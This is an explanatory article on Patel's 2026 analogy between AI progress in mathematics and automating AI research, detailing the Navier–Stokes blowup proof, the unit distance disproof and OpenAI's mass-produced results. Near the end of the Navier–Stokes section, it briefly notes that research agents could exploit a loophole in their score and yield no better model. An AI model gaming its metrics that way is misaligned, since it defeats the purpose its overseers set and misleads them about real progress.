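# Dwarkesh Patel's analogy between AI progress in mathematics and the automation of AI research

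## What Patel argues and why he changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster and essayist who publishes long interviews with AI researchers, company heads and mathematicians. With Gavin Leech he wrote *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025. Through 2025 and the first half of 2026 he doubted that AI would soon match human experts in every field. In November 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI will soon do AI research as well as the best human researchers. He relies heavily on a comparison with mathematics, where AI went in about three years from unreliable arithmetic to solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. He thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI has mastered.

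### The two forecasts

Patel thinks AIs "as good as the best humans at AI research" are a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He also expects superintelligence by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year" (2027). He uses the term to mean AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

The two forecasts are linked by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Patel expects that once AIs can do the research, they will make a great deal of progress in a single year. Eleven days after the essay, Patel (2026) estimated in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that this would match the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, OpenAI models from 2020 and 2026.

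Other forecasters distinguish between the same milestones. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses two terms from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over AI research, while a "top-expert-dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

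Patel's comparison with mathematics supports only his forecast about AI research. His argument for superintelligence by 2030 also requires the feedback loop to run fast. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord analyzes such loops mathematically and finds that growth heading for infinity at a finite date is harder to reach than recent models inspired by economics suggest. Patel doesn't need growth that extreme, since one very fast year would be enough. But Ord also points out that each round of the loop takes time, and if each better model takes months to build, few rounds fit into a year.

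### What he believed before

Patel writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. AGI is roughly an AI that can do the whole range of things a person can.

His reason was that AI models learn badly on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building small tools with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help produce his show. He came to think that big companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because the models lacked some fundamental abilities, not because management was stodgy. The ability he missed most was continual learning, which is how a new employee gets better at a job by doing it.

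In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he turned this into a dilemma. AI labs were paying for practice environments that taught models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't.

In June 2026 Patel put numbers on this complaint in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which concerns sample efficiency, meaning how much data a learner needs to become competent. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the top of that range, a model is trained on about a million times as much text as a person takes in.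 Most of this text is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But Patel found the same inefficiency after pretraining. A pretrained model in effect needs a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while a human programmer does not.

He also considered whether larger models would close the gap, and thought not. His argument rests on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its data. In the form that the Chinchilla paper made standard, the error is a sum:

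L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Size and data enter in separate terms, so making the model infinitely large removes only A/N^α. The data term can then be larger for the same total error, which means the model needs less text. Patel estimates that it needs only about ten times less, which is a small saving compared with the gap of thousands to millions.

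In the June essay, Patel described the laboratories' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He ended by asking whether AIs that learn so inefficiently could find the remaining ideas on the way to human-like learning, and left the answer for a later post.

In the November essay, Patel answers yes. In the follow-up he still holds that weak learning makes models less productive, but he no longer believes it will keep them from doing AI research. He says he changed his mind in the three months before the essay, because of his arguments with other people and the progress he was watching in mathematics. Two of those conversations are public. On 11 September he released *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a debate among three researchers. Six days later he released *Noam Brown* (Patel,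 2026), an interview about what the sudden progress in mathematics implies for automating AI research. He also points to signs that AI already speeds up work inside the laboratories, including an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

### Why mathematics

Mathematics is a verifiable domain, meaning that one can check answers easily and reliably. This helps in judging an AI's output, and it helps even more in training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this the major new stage of training in 2025. Karpathy wrote that practice on mathematics and coding puzzles led models to break problems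 into intermediate steps on their own.

The method needs a lot of compute, the calculation used to train, test or run a model. The model must also already have some chance of finding a right answer, or there is no success to reinforce. Finally, the method needs a way to check answers. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that reinforcement learning could give expert-level performance "given the right feedback loop". At the time, he thought this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

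Developers now often run such models as AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code runner. In an interview with Patel, Karpathy compares an agent to an employee or intern you would hire (excerpted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy*).

Patel tells the progress in mathematics as a ladder:

| Date | What AI could do |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
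| 2024 | Could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest |
| 2025 | Won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest such contest |
| Early 2026 | Solved open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős |
| September 2026 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar award |

Patel's account makes the early progress look a little too steep. In a June 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, recalled that AI only narrowly missed Olympiad gold in 2024. It could solve a geometry problem in nineteen seconds but struggled with combinatorics, and that year's exam had two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind had built its 2024 entry specially for the contest, whereas Patel seems to have general-purpose chatbots in mind, so both accounts may be right. Patel himself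 qualifies AI's results on the Erdős problems, noting that perhaps nobody had tried those particular ones and that a similar solution was already in the literature. Neither correction changes the overall picture much, because the distance from near-gold in 2024 to a Millennium Prize problem two years later is still very large.

It is harder to say what such a climb implies for other kinds of work, and Patel has been wrong about this before. In 2023 he asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson expected gold to be one more benchmark, after which life would go on much as before, and he was right. By June 2026 Patel was asking whether AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

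Sanderson thought it would depend on what the solution looked like. An AI might solve a famous problem by noticing a connection between two existing fields, which one would expect a system that has read everything to be good at. That would reveal little about how well it could do office work, since the hard part of a job like video editing isn't finding connections between fields. Having to build a whole new theory first would be a sign of a much more general intelligence.

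Patel bases the November essay's argument on the less flattering of these descriptions. He grants that AI has done best in the parts of mathematics where checking is easy, such as finding counterexamples, and has done much less to develop new theory. But he claims that AI research mostly needs the kind of work AI already does well.

### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

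1. AI now excels at well-scoped, checkable mathematics. A problem is well-scoped when its goal is settled in advance, so that it is clear what counts as solving it. The evidence is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which took 88 hours, and the hundreds of further results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

2. AI succeeds there through great persistence and an unusual capacity to connect known ideas from neighbouring fields. Those same results test this premise too, above all the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n dots can lie exactly one unit apart. What matters here is how the AI found its answers.

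3. AI research rewards the same kind of work. Laboratories want recipes that make training more efficient or models smarter, and Patel says they have little interest in theory for its own sake. Ord's objection that there is more to mathematics than proof bears on this premise, because it raises the matter of what each field is for. So does the history of the transformer, the network design of 2017 that today's language models use: Patel thinks researchers could have put it together two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

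4. AI research has verifiable proxies, measurable scores that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Patel's leading example is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He also suggests timing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows what agents do when they have such a score to work on. Full-size training runs test the premise from the other side, since there each reading of the score costs a great deal.

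The conclusion of Patel's argument is that AI will automate AI research, much as it has come to solve well-scoped problems in mathematics. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up work at Anthropic and OpenAI are directly relevant to this claim.

Few people would now dispute the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth, and the two fields differ most plainly on the fourth. A program can check a proof line by line, and a proof that passes is what the mathematician wanted, whereas a better score in AI research is only evidence of a better model, and some scores are better evidence than others.

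Patel told Sanderson that there is "really no fundamental difference between a benchmark and a training environment", so a skill that can't be scored is hard to train with current methods. If some part of AI research has no good proxy, AIs will be both harder to evaluate on it and slower to learn it.

The step from Patel's premises to his conclusion also needs scrutiny, because a field's best researchers do more than solve well-scoped problems. Someone has to decide which problems are worth the effort. Patel argues that this choice matters less in AI research. A mathematician may care about a conjecture mainly for the theory that a proof might produce, whereas a laboratory looking for a cheaper way to train models can use one without understanding why it works. Testing a long list of candidate ideas would therefore be far more valuable in machine learning than in mathematics.

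### "Do you have a real job?"

A reader named Jim, who writes as The 1690 Project, commented under the essay that Patel could not have a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim said he had such a job and was seeing nothing like the progress Patel described.

In his follow-up, Patel concedes most of the observation. He says current models are worse than people at almost everything. By his figure, information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-scoped coding tasks are a small part of that. He argues that AI reaches or passes human level where there are plenty of verifiable proxies, and that AI research has them but most people's jobs don't. So someone like Jim could see very little change while AI research was speeding up a great deal.

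His claim is about narrow progress, which he expects to have general effects because AI research produces better AI. He describes GPT-6 as still a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. Yet it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. He thinks another advance of that size, within a year of getting a GPT-7 or GPT-8 that is good enough at research, would produce systems that are generally capable in the way people are.

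He supports this with examples of learning methods that spread beyond their original tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, using school mathematics and simple coding problems. People now use these models for many other tasks.

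If Patel is right, what Jim sees at work is weak evidence against the forecast, and the relevant evidence has to come from AI research itself. Patel's reply is less secure when it moves from narrow to general progress, because that step conflicts somewhat with what he wrote in June. He argued then that models had been improving mainly because laboratories trained them on more and better data, much of it commissioned from experts in one trade at a time, such as lawyers, management consultants and specialists in polishing Word files. If every skill needs its own examples, a better learning method helps less than the history of the transformer suggests.

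Patel responds that public pretraining datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. But this only addresses pretraining, and the lawyers and consultants mostly supply examples for the later stages of training. To do without them, the automated researchers would have to find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, the problem Patel had left open in June.

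## Navier–Stokes: one famous problem solved in 88 hours

The most famous result Patel relies on concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. But mathematicians did not know whether the equations always give physically possible answers. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question a Millennium Prize problem.

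### A flow that reaches infinite speed

For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to one, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

The unknowns are u, the velocity of the fluid at every point and moment, and p, the pressure. The first line is Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) for a small piece of fluid, as Charles Fefferman explains in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the official statement of the prize problem. The two terms on the left add up to the acceleration, and the three on the right are forces.

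| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ∂u/∂t | How fast the velocity at a fixed point is changing |
| (u·∇)u | The change a piece of fluid undergoes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different |
| −∇p | The push from high pressure towards low pressure |
| νΔu | Friction inside the fluid, which evens out differences in speed; ν is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water |
| f | Any outside force, such as gravity |

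The second line means that fluid never piles up: as much flows into any small region as flows out.

A fluid that starts out smooth, with no jumps in its velocity or in any of the velocity's rates of change, will stay smooth for a while, but perhaps not forever. The term (u·∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change, so fast motion can make itself faster. For example, when a flow stretches a spinning column of fluid, the column gets thinner and spins faster, like a skater pulling in her arms. Friction counteracts this, but if it is too weak, the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit as a definite time approaches, and mathematicians say that the flow "blows up". A speed of 1/√(1−t) does this at t = 1. It is 10 at t = 0.99 and 100 at t = 0.9999, and has no finite value at t = 1 itself.

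Caltech's *Pushing the boundaries of fluid equations* compares a blowup to a simulated car that accelerates to 50 mph, then to 60, then instantly to infinite speed. Anyone watching would conclude that something was wrong with the simulation. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so a blowup would mean that the equations fail to describe them. It would make little practical difference. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September that engineers and forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, and that a blowup would not radically change how they model the weather.

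Under Fefferman's text, proving any one of four statements wins the prize. In statements A and B, smooth flows always stay smooth when there is no outside force. In C and D, some smooth starting flow, together with some smooth outside force, leads to a breakdown. A and C concern a fluid filling all of space, while B and D concern a flow that repeats periodically in space. Someone who wants to prove a breakdown can therefore choose the force, which turned out to be very important.

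### What OpenAI's agents found

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of statements C and D, described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) restates the main theorem: for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that sets a resting fluid in motion and drives its speed to infinity at t = 1, while the fluid's energy stays finite throughout.

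The flow is a vortex that spirals inward while it stretches, which OpenAI compares to spaghetti. Its speed can become infinite while its energy stays finite because the fastest fluid occupies a shrinking core. The core has a radius of about (1−t)^(1/2) and a length of about (1−t)^(1/2−h), where h is a positive number smaller than 1/100. Both shrink to zero as time t approaches 1, and the radius shrinks slightly faster. The speed grows at most like (1−t)^(−1/2−h). Kinetic energy is proportional to speed squared times volume, so the core's energy is at most about (1−t)^(1/2−3h), which also shrinks to zero.

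The construction finds the flow first and then computes the force from it. Any incompressible flow solves the equations with some force f, which is whatever is left over when the flow is put into the first equation. If the flow reaches infinite speed, f normally becomes infinite too, so the agents had to find a flow whose enormous terms cancel exactly enough to keep f smooth. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes the solution as a symmetric swirling flow, which would need a singular force on its own, combined with fine oscillations. The agents added these oscillations so that their average effect would compensate for the singular part and leave a smooth force.

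### Ten thousand agents at work

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other well-known problems. The model ran as a system of agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, and agents could message others in their own group. Some groups working on Navier–Stokes received versions A and B of the problem and others received C and D, so the system searched for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

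OpenAI had also included some problems it considered easier, such as the blowup question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours, showing that a blowup can occur even with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a version of the model with more training when it became available.

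The researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received insights from the others in this way. It had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

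Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of a single agent running continuously. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. These figures are probably too high, since many of the agents joined partway through. Patel told Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, that the 130 billion tokens used on the problem correspond to 4,000 years of one person thinking full time. The 440-year and 4,000-year estimates are consistent if an agent produces text about nine times as fast as a person thinks.

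The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or one for about every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have worked alone for long stretches. Brown explained that they used so many agents because models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Running agents in parallel is faster but less efficient, because no single agent knows everything the others have found. Brown admitted that researchers don't yet have good science on how this works with thousands of agents, so it is hard to say how much of the work was duplicated. The Euler problem had taken roughly 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the Navier–Stokes total.

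Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated a similar figure. The 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems together would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI spent several times the value of the prize, which it does not intend to claim.

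### What a proof checker certifies

After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. OpenAI has released the files, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check without trusting the company.

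Lean can check a proof regardless of who wrote it or how badly it reads. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was using AI on closely related problems, called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read", but Lean could still verify the result.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Quanta Magazine notes that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. For Navier–Stokes, this includes checking that the formal version requires a smooth force and a positive viscosity. This is a small job compared with reading the proof, since Fefferman's four statements take up about a page and even Lei and Ren's simplified proof is more than a hundred pages long.

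This division of labour makes it practical to set thousands of agents on one problem. Nobody could read millions of messages between agents, but that isn't necessary, because almost every attempt can fail as long as one succeeds and a machine can confirm it. Without a proof checker, the agents might well produce plausible but wrong proofs faster than experts could find the errors.

But here Lean was used only at the end. OpenAI does not explain in its post how the agents decided which partial results to trust during the 88 hours. They must have relied largely on their own judgement, which was evidently good enough to complete a very long argument. This is encouraging for Patel's position, because if agents can work for days without a definitive test of each step, they may also be useful in fields where such tests are expensive.

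### Who had the idea

The strategy of using an outside force goes back to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most people working on blowup looked for it with computer simulations and then proved that the numerical errors did not matter. In his 2021 dissertation under Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa instead approached the problem without computers. By 2023 the two had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, though with a rough outside force. To meet the terms of the prize, someone still had to make the force smooth and account for friction.

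Their method builds a flow in layers, and Tao explains it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force it needs. Suppose one already has a smooth flow u_lo with a smooth force f_lo. One then adds a small-scale ripple u_hi, which appears shortly before the blowup time and requires an extra force f_hi:

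N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

The ripple must be large while the extra force stays tiny. Repeating this with ever finer ripples can make the combined flow reach infinite speed while the combined force stays smooth. In a shorter note, Tao (2026) describes how the existing flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, so that it dominates the motion by the time the next one starts.

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year extending this method with help from several AI models. Progress was slow until August 2026, when they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced this late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao had by then judged it very likely that their method would extend to Navier–Stokes.

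Buckmaster believes the timing was no coincidence. According to Scientific American, he says OpenAI already had a team on the problem but sought outside help only after hearing about his work with Alpöge. The pair had used OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster asked whether the company's models had benefited from this. The central issue in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) is whether researchers can safely use an AI lab's tools for unpublished discoveries.

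OpenAI agrees that a rumour started its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, or that anyone accessed specific user data. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It also recognises that Alpöge and Buckmaster were the first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

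The public evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI has an innocent explanation for considering outside forces, because it tried all four official versions of the problem, and C and D allow such forces. The proofs also seem to work differently. In the layered method, the ripples build up the infinite speed, whereas in OpenAI's construction, as Lei and Ren describe it, the underlying vortex already reaches infinite speed and the oscillations repair the force. But OpenAI could still have received a hint about where to look, and few people had been looking there. Even a rumour with no mathematical content would have helped, because it suggested that a famous problem was within reach.

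The dispute matters less to Patel's comparison than one might expect. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI efforts relied heavily on the work of the two, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Fefferman had written in the official problem statement that a solution would probably need "some deep, new ideas". People came up with one such idea, and AI developed it into a solution.

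### Blowup without an outside force

OpenAI's result disappointed many specialists, who wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, with no external force (f = 0). In Joseph Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Córdoba defended the version with a force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to one.

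Constantin and colleagues showed that one can't simply remove the force from OpenAI's construction. Their argument relies on analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. In OpenAI's flow, a small core around the point of blowup is perfectly symmetric about its axis. If the force were zero, or analytic, the velocity would also be analytic at every moment before the blowup, and the core's symmetry would extend to the whole flow. But a fully symmetric flow with these growth rates never reaches infinite speed, so there would be no blowup. The argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's force because it is zero outside a bounded region but not everywhere, which is impossible for an analytic function.

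Lei and Ren show that the force can be arbitrarily weak, though they cannot reduce it to zero. They restart the flow from a moment shortly before the blowup and rescale it, so the fluid is already moving at the start.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the version without a force. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and that Lean has verified the proof. They also released a readable proof for the Euler equations without a force, together with Matei Coiculescu.

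Their Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that specialists had thought might work. A computer first constructs an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales and shorter intervals. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. In this flow the speed grows no faster than (1−t)^(−1/2), whereas in OpenAI's it grows slightly faster. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work to count as properly written.

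The objection that AI had solved the wrong problem held for only about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But the later proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do unaided, because two mathematicians directed the work.

### What carries over to AI research

The Navier–Stokes problem had features that suited AI agents, and AI research shares only some of them. Fefferman had stated the problem 26 years earlier, precisely enough that the agents could work on it without asking anyone what he meant. But that precision also let them satisfy the statement in a way that many experts thought did not address what mattered about the problem. Even in mathematics, a formal target can fall short of what people want. The harm there is limited because the agents still prove something, even if it is less interesting, whereas an AI laboratory whose agents exploit a loophole in its score could end up with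 no better model.

The effort was also unusually easy to scale up. The agents needed computing power mostly for their own reasoning, so OpenAI could speed up the search by assigning more agents to it. Agents doing AI research also have to run experiments, and they would compete with one another for the chips to run them on.

OpenAI's researchers contributed more than the 88-hour figure suggests. They noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, moved agents to that problem, and arranged for the groups to share their findings. This took little time compared with the agents' work, but deciding where to put effort is a large part of a senior researcher's job. Patel answers such doubts by arguing that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem even though it cannot yet ask powerful questions, so lacking this ability is less of an obstacle than people assume.

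By Sanderson's test, the proof is closer to completing existing work than to building a new theory. The agents had a published strategy to draw on and a definite gap to close. Patel's argument requires no more originality from AI than this, but it does require AI research to be full of similar gaps, where the main idea has been published but nobody has made it work.

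## The unit distance conjecture and the 722 manuscripts: open problems solved in bulk

The search for a Navier–Stokes blowup used thousands of agents and cost several million dollars. Most of the results Patel has in mind were far cheaper, since a single model typically found them in a few hours. One of the first that mathematicians admired for its own sake dates from May 2026. It answers the question of how many pairs of n dots can lie exactly one unit apart, which Patel mentions only as an example of an abstruse question.

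### Counting pairs on a grid

Erdős posed the question in 1946. In a 10 by 10 square grid of dots with neighbours one unit apart, each of the 10 rows and 10 columns contains 9 neighbouring pairs, for a total of 180. A large square grid of n dots gives about 2n pairs, roughly twice as many as n dots in a line.

The same grid has more unit distances at a different scale. Two dots a knight's move apart (one step one way, two steps the other) are √5 apart. There are four such directions, not counting reversals, and each fits into the grid in 9 × 8 = 72 places, which makes 288 pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these into unit distances. In larger grids, shrinking by √65 gives even more, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49), which allows eight directions.

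| Distance counted | Pairs in a 10 × 10 grid | Pairs in a 100 × 100 grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 180 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 288 | 38,808 |
| √65 | 144 | 72,144 |

Erdős took this further by choosing distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in many different ways. He obtained n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

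Mathematicians could prove only much weaker bounds. Erdős showed that n dots have at most about n^(3/2) unit pairs, using the fact that two circles of radius one cross in at most two points. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, where it still stood in May 2026.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May, in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, that Erdős's conjecture is false. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. The first proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014.

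The gain appears only for enormous sets of dots. If C is about 0.7, as a standard estimate suggests, the new arrangement overtakes Erdős's grid when the number of dots has something like 10²¹ digits. No computer could have found the counterexample by trying out arrangements, so it had to come from a mathematical argument.

### How the counterexample works

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, published a simpler version with their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

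The argument starts by treating each dot in the grid as a Gaussian integer, a complex number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Two dots are one unit apart when their difference is a complex number of size 1, so the goal is a set of dots whose differences include many such numbers.

Prime numbers can be used to construct numbers of size 1. In the Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime because it splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Similarly, 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and gives (5 + 12i)/13. With k primes that split, choosing one of the two factors of each gives about 2^k numbers of size 1. But each additional prime is larger and requires a larger grid, which is why Erdős's method gains so little.

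OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. It used number fields, systems in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as with fractions. The degree of a number field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, so the field of numbers a + bi has degree 2. In a field of degree 2f, a suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair, so a single prime offers 2^f choices.

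The number of dots also grows exponentially with f, say as A^f. If the number of unit pairs grows as B^f, and B is larger than A, then n dots have about n^(log B / log A) unit pairs. This exponent is greater than 1 and doesn't shrink as f grows, which the conjecture ruled out.

The numbers in such a field form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, but the dots have to lie in a plane. Projecting a lattice onto a plane usually changes the distances between its points. The model therefore used fields with a special symmetry, in which a number that has size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Keeping only one coordinate then puts the dots in a plane and preserves the unit distances.

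Two effects could still spoil the construction. In larger number fields, the numbers usually spread further apart, and factorisation into primes may stop being unique, which eliminates some of the choices. The model's proof needed an infinite sequence of fields in which both effects stay limited while the chosen primes keep splitting. Work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s had shown how to build such sequences, called infinite class field towers. The simplified proof uses one tower and one splitting prime, 101. It yields an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture.

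Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier papers. Others had already used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions, where a high-dimensional lattice is an obvious choice. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about points in a plane. This is very close to the kind of connection Patel describes, between two existing fields that few people know equally well.

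### Why specialists had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists in the *Remarks* the conditions a person would have had to meet to find the counterexample. They would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, think other number fields worth a long investigation, and know enough class field theory to see that the towers already existed. Each condition is unlikely by itself, and very few people met all of them.

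The obvious first step also looks unpromising. Sawin explains that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed number field gives almost exactly Erdős's bound again. It would be reasonable to conclude that the choice of field doesn't matter and stop there. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but that requires keeping track of many quantities at once with little intuition, and it often fails.

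Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort on constructing a counterexample and relatively little on proving the conjecture. It went quickly through many ideas from different parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. Its persistence included pursuing directions that an expert would have judged unlikely to succeed, as well as working for a long time.

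Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had gathered experts like the nine a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time the nine spent studying OpenAI's proof. But nobody had a reason to gather them. If she is right, the model's advantage had less to do with deeper insight than with how easily it could be set to work on a problem.

Her claim is hard to test because the experts already knew the answer when she made it, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were. The 3SUM result, which followed in October, is a better test because experts had tried a similar approach and failed.

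### Four thousand problems, 372 results

In May OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts from a much larger trial. It had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of those problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

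The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000 in *On mass-produced math*. Leech is Patel's co-author.

The model made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems posed, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own count, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That means it fully solved about 5.9% of all the problems posed and solved special cases of about 2.5%.

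| Outcome | Number of problems | Share of the 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved in full | 234 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 37 | 0.9% |
| No published result | 3,628 | 90.7% |

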